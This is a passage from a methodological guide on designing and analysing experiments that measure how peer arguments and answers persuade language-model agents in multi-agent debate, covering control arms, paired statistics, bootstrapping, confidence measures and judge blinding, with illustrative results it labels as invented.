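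The peer's text comes before the receiver's own earlier response on half of the questions and after it on the other half. An experiment with several peers also has to vary the disagreeing peer's position. When Hao and colleagues varied the number of correct peers on 250 questions, they rotated the peers through the four positions almost equally. They also mixed the calls for different arms, so that if a commercial provider updated its model halfway through, the change would affect every arm and not just the last one.

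A template error can easily add a second difference between arms. *CITECHOICE* (2026), a study of how search agents choose which documents to cite, checks for this automatically. Before each replay, its program compares the altered conversation with the original and stops if anything except the feature under test has changed. All 452 trials passed. A persuasion experiment can apply the same check to each set of five prompts, allowing differences only in the part of the prompt reserved for the peer.

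### Frozen and live peers

In the first round after the initial answers, receivers in every arm respond to the same set of saved messages. If the debate then continues with live peers, the messages can differ between arms. Suppose a receiver in the tank problem adopts C after reading the full message, but keeps B after seeing only the bare answer. The peer may simply agree with the receiver that chose C, but will probably argue against the one that kept B. By the next round, the arms differ in the peer's position and tone as well as in whether the receiver can read reasons.

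Looking only at receivers that have not yet switched doesn't solve the problem. If 42% adopt the peer's answer after a full message and 24% after a bare answer, the receivers left in the full-message arm have already seen an argument and not switched. They are probably harder to persuade than those left in the answer-only arm, so the two groups are no longer comparable.

Batra and colleagues ran debate and reflection arms for twelve rounds, and the two diverged quickly. In 70% of Llama's debating groups, no agent changed its answer after the first exchange, compared with 14% of its reflecting groups. Between rounds 1 and 11, Qwen's responses grew by an average of 224 characters in debate and shrank by 69 in reflection. A placebo that matches the length of the peer's messages in the first exchange may therefore be too short later.

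Live peers are still the right choice for some questions. A developer who wants to know whether three rounds of full debate work better than three rounds of exchanging bare answers should run both procedures live and compare their final results. *The Cost of Consensus* compares whole teams in this way. The comparison includes every effect of how agents communicate, including replies to objections, but does not isolate the effect of an argument on one receiver.

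With a frozen peer, the experimenter knows exactly what differed between arms, but the peer can't answer the receiver's objections or withdraw a bad argument. The effect of its single message could therefore be smaller or larger than the effect of a real conversation.

A compromise is to run a live debate, save its state at the start of a later round, and build all five arms from that state for a single reply. The arms are then as well controlled as in the first round. The estimate applies only to receivers in the state the debate has left them in, and few of them may still disagree with a peer. Limiting each branch to one reply keeps differences from accumulating over later turns, as they did in the Werewolf replays. Li and colleagues decided against rewording the speeches of every player except one, because the replays would then have shared little conversation with the original, adding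 noise and cost.

### From five rates to five effects

The outcome is whether the receiver's second answer matches the peer's saved answer. In the no-peer and placebo arms, the receiver has not seen that answer, so a match there comes from drift. The invented results are:

| Arm | Receivers giving the peer's answer |
|---|---|
| No peer | 10% |
| Content-free placebo | 12% |
| Answer-only | 24% |
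| Rationale-only | 31% |
| Full message | 42% |

Five effects follow by subtraction:

| Effect | Calculation | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Having text in the peer's place | 12 − 10 | 2 |
| The peer's position | 24 − 12 | 12 |
| The argument, without the stated answer | 31 − 12 | 19 |
| The argument, when the answer is also shown | 42 − 24 | 18 |
| Interaction of answer and argument | 42 − 24 − 31 + 12 | −1 |

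Comparison with the other arms divides the 42% adoption rate in the full-message arm into 10 percentage points that occur with no peer, 2 from the presence of text, 12 from the peer's position and 18 from the argument. By this account, the argument is responsible for less than half of the adoptions. Someone who ran only the full-message arm might attribute all of them to the peer's arguments.

The 18 points may still include an effect of the message's length and form. A sixth arm could measure that effect by combining the answer with generic text of the same length as the argument. If 27% of receivers adopted the answer in that arm, only 15 of the 18 points would depend on the argument's content. Researchers need to run a leakage test before attributing the 19 points from the rationale-only arm to the argument.

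The interaction of −1 point means that the answer and argument together move slightly fewer receivers than their separate effects would predict. The additivity residual used by Batra and colleagues would be 3 points here, because it reverses the sign of the interaction, which gives 1 point, and, as shown earlier, also includes the 2-point effect of text.

The size of an interaction also depends on the scale. The answer raises adoption by 12 percentage points without the argument (from 12% to 24%) and by 11 with it (from 31% to 42%), so the effects look nearly additive in percentage points. But the answer multiplies the odds of adoption by 2.3 without the argument and by only 1.6 with it, so the effects are clearly less than additive in log-odds. A report should therefore state the scale before describing two effects as independent.

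### How precise the 18 points are

Each receiver took part in both the answer-only and full-message arms, so the experimenter can compare its two responses directly. The 400 questions might divide like this:

| | Adopted after full message | Did not adopt after full message |
|---|---|---|
| **Adopted after bare answer** | 72 | 24 |
| **Did not adopt after bare answer** | 96 | 208 |

The two responses differ in 120 of the 400 pairs (30%), and only these discordant pairs contribute to the effect. In 96 of them, the receiver adopted the answer only when it came with an argument, and in the other 24 only when it came without one. The argument's effect is therefore (96 − 24)/400, or 18 percentage points. The argument may have been unconvincing in the 24 pairs, or the responses may have varied by chance.

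If $p_d$ is the share of discordant pairs, $\delta$ the effect and $N$ the number of questions, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_d - \delta^2}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.30 - 0.18^2}{400}} \approx 0.026.$$

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives an approximate 95% interval of plus or minus 5 points, or about 13 to 23. If each arm had its own set of 400 questions, the interval would be plus or minus 6.4 points, and matching the precision of the paired design would take about 640 questions per arm.

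An experiment of this size is too small to estimate the smaller effects precisely. If 15% of pairs are discordant between the placebo and no-peer arms, the 2-point effect of text has an interval of nearly plus or minus 4 points. Narrowing that to plus or minus 1.5 points would take about 2,550 questions. The interaction is even harder to estimate because it combines the noise of four arms. If any two arms are as strongly correlated as those in the table above, its interval is about plus or minus 7 points, so an estimate of −1 is compatible with a substantial interaction in either direction.

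### Resampling whole questions

The formula assumes one receiver per question. Many experiments use several receivers, whose results are not independent because they respond to the same question and often to the same peer messages. An unusually persuasive wrong answer can sway all of them.

The usual remedy is a bootstrap that resamples whole questions:

1. Draw 400 questions at random from the original 400, allowing repeats.
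2. For each question drawn, include every receiver's responses in every arm.
3. Recalculate the five rates and their differences.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of results.

Suppose the experimenter adds four more receivers per question, making 2,000 in total. If all 2,000 were independent, the interval for the 18-point effect would shrink from 5.1 to 2.3 points on either side. But suppose the effects on two receivers of the same question have a correlation $\rho$ of 0.3. With $m$ receivers per question, the variance is larger than it would be for independent receivers by a factor of

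$$1 + (m - 1)\rho = 1 + 4 \times 0.3 = 2.2.$$

The correct interval is therefore about plus or minus 3.4 points. Extra receivers help, but much less than extra questions would.

Hao and colleagues resampled whole questions 20,000 times to get their interval of 27.5% to 31.2% for strict conformity. Treating the 3,277 pairs as independent would have given about 27.7% to 30.9%. The wider interval implies that the pairs carry about as much information as 2,300 independent ones.

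Questions can also be related to one another. Batra and colleagues wrote 610 of their 2,400 benchmark questions by varying 156 base items, for example by raising the stakes of a moral dilemma. They recommend keeping related variants together when resampling, but the procedure they describe for their own intervals resamples individual questions. Some of those intervals may therefore be too narrow, especially for values and safety questions, which include nearly all of the variants.

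### Changed options, probabilities and stated confidence

Whether the receiver changes its chosen option matters most to someone who will use the answer, and a program can record this without interpretation. This measure misses receivers that move only partway toward another option, so experimenters also measure the adoption margin.

The plain probability of an option is less useful when a model is almost certain. In the opinion debates that Qian studied, the probability of the option a receiver already held barely moved after a peer disagreed, rising by 3.0 percentage points for Qwen3.8-27B and falling by 1.3 for Inkling. Yet when Qwen rated its own earlier statement after such a disagreement, its most likely rating dropped from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases, a change that option probabilities alone would not have shown.

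Log-odds are more sensitive than probabilities near certainty. A fall from 99.9% to 99% is less than one percentage point but 2.3 logits. This can also mislead, because a large shift in logits may leave the receiver almost certain to give the same answer. Reporting adoption next to the margin shows whether the shift had practical consequences.

The measurement can come before or after the receiver's reasoning, as long as it comes at the same point in every arm. Batra and colleagues read the margin before the receiver writes any reasoning. Hao and colleagues record the probability of the answer letter after the reasoning, and they warn against treating it as a measure of earlier uncertainty. If the receiver has just written "so the tank takes 22.5 minutes", C will have a high probability even if the receiver was uncertain at the start.

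Researchers can also ask a model to give its confidence as a number, which works with any commercial service, but the numbers tend to bunch near the top of the scale. GPT-4o's average stated confidence in its first answers was 99.5 out of 100 when it was right and 97.2 when it was wrong. Stated confidence averaged 96.4 for pairs that later changed in the no-peer arm and 97.4 for pairs that did not change in any arm. The probability of the answer letter separated the last two groups somewhat better, at 84.5% and 88.6%, but it also varied widely within each group. Stated confidence is therefore a poor substitute for the adoption margin.

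All of these measures require a final answer from the receiver. Batra and colleagues allowed responses of up to 2,048 tokens, because a limit of 512 would have cut off 28% to 50% of Qwen's responses before the final answer. If receivers write more after reading an argument, a low limit removes more answers from the full-message arm than from the others. Counting those missing answers as refusals to adopt would make the argument look less persuasive than it was.

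### Moves toward and away from the truth

The 18-point effect doesn't show whether the arguments helped. For that, the experimenter has to divide the questions according to who was right at the start. The invented results might look like this:

| First answers | Questions | Adopted after bare answer | Adopted after full message | Added by the argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver right, peer wrong | 150 | 30 (20%) | 57 (38%) | 27 |
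| Receiver wrong, peer right | 150 | 48 (32%) | 75 (50%) | 27 |
| Both wrong | 100 | 18 (18%) | 36 (36%) | 18 |

The argument raises adoption by 18 points in every row. It produces 27 extra errors and 27 extra corrections, so accuracy doesn't change (ignoring switches to answers the peer did not give). The persuasion effect is real, but good arguments persuade the receiver no more than bad ones.

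Rates of correction should include only receivers that had a correct answer to adopt. Among the GPT-4o receivers that started with a wrong answer no peer shared, 49.2% had no peer with the right answer, and only 11.3% faced a majority that was right. Including those with no correct peer would make receivers look more reluctant to accept corrections than they are.

An attempt to reduce conformity shows why it matters to measure changes from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong. Hao and colleagues told receivers not to change an answer just because other agents disagreed, and to switch only for a concrete reason. They first tested this instruction on receivers that had started with the right answer, had kept it when alone and seemed most likely to switch to a peer's wrong answer. Accuracy rose by 14.6 points. But the instruction could only prevent errors in this group, because no receiver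 had a wrong answer to correct.

They then tried it on the fifth of receivers that seemed most likely to adopt a peer's answer, right or wrong. Changes from right to wrong fell by 1.4 points, changes from wrong to right by 2.1, and changes from one wrong answer to another by 5.5. Accuracy changed by −0.8 points, with an interval of −3.5 to 2.0. Reporting only the overall drop in adoption could have made this look like a success.

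### Hiding the peers from the judge

A program can read an option letter, but free-text answers need a person or a model to score them. In clinical trials, the clinicians who assess patients are often not told which treatment each patient received, because their expectations could affect the assessment. In a debate experiment, seeing the peers' messages could similarly bias the judge's scoring.

Guerra and colleagues tested this with the free-text answers from their experiment on named peers. Six models rated the truthfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, once without the peers' statements and once with them. The answer was identical both times, so any consistent difference came from the judge.

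They fitted a statistical model with a separate coefficient, $\gamma$, for each judge. A positive $\gamma$ means that seeing the peers raises the judge's ratings when all the peers are correct and lowers them when all are wrong. A negative $\gamma$ means the reverse. In this kind of model, seeing six correct peers multiplies the odds of a rating above any given level by $e^{\gamma}$, and seeing six wrong ones divides the odds by the same factor. On TruthfulQA, the results were:

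| Judge | $\gamma$ (95% interval) | $e^{\gamma}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +0.637 (0.607 to 0.668) | 1.89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.008 (−0.037 to 0.022) | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o | −0.096 (−0.163 to −0.030) | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.172 (−0.230 to −0.114) | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.237 (−0.304 to −0.169) | 0.79 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.327 (−0.359 to −0.295) | 0.72 |

The GPT coefficients come from separate fits, so their sizes are not strictly comparable with the others. The difference between correct and wrong peers would look larger than it does in blind ratings if Mistral were the informed judge, and smaller if Gemma were. Averaging the judges' ratings could hide both distortions. The direction of the distortion can also depend on the benchmark, since Qwen's coefficient was near zero here but +0.46 on ARC-Challenge.

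The cause of the negative coefficients is unclear. Perhaps a mediocre answer looks better next to six false statements than alone. The statistical model has no variable for whether an answer agrees with the peers, so it cannot test this explanation.

Hiding the peers removes this distortion but doesn't make a judge accurate. Without seeing the peers, the four open-weight judges agreed only weakly with one another, at 0.235 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Guerra and colleagues also had them rate answers already known to be right or wrong:

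| | Without the correct answer | With the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Known-correct answers rated 4 or 5 | 73.3% | 97.5% |
| Average rating of correct answers | 3.91 | 4.90 |
| Average rating of wrong answers | 2.32 | 1.60 |

When the judges had to rely on their own knowledge, more than a quarter of correct answers therefore did not get a high rating. The 97.5% probably overstates how well the judges would do on ordinary answers with the same help, because the known-correct answers came from the benchmark's own key and the judges were apparently comparing each one with a copy of itself. An agent's answer in its own words would be harder to match.

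In a persuasion experiment, the judge can identify which option, if any, the receiver's answer supports, which is easier than rating whether the answer is true. The experimenter can check the judge's accuracy on a sample of answers with known options, then compare the judge's choices with the peer's saved answer.

Removing the peers' messages from the judge's prompt may still not be enough to hide the arm, because the receiver can mention its peers in its response. In the long debates run by Batra and colleagues, the share of Llama's responses that referred to other agents rose from 39% to 60%, while Qwen's stayed at 20% to 22%. A judge that reads "my peer is right that..." can tell which arm the response came from. Asking the receiver for a separate one-sentence answer and showing the judge only that sentence avoids most of this problem.

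### What to report for each arm

Readers can check the subtractions only if they know what each receiver saw:

| Arm | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| No peer | The exact request, how much of the receiver's earlier response the prompt contains, and how often the new answer matches the unseen peer's |
| Content-free placebo | The source and number of texts, their length in tokens next to the real messages, and any answers they contain |
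| Answer-only | The wording of the answer line, any padding or labels, and how many peers support each option |
| Rationale-only | What the editing removed, and how often the remaining text still reveals the answer |
| Full message | Which model wrote the message, how often it was right, and whether peers were frozen or live |
| Every arm | The numbers of questions, receivers and calls, the share of unreadable answers, moves toward and away from the truth, and what any judge could see |
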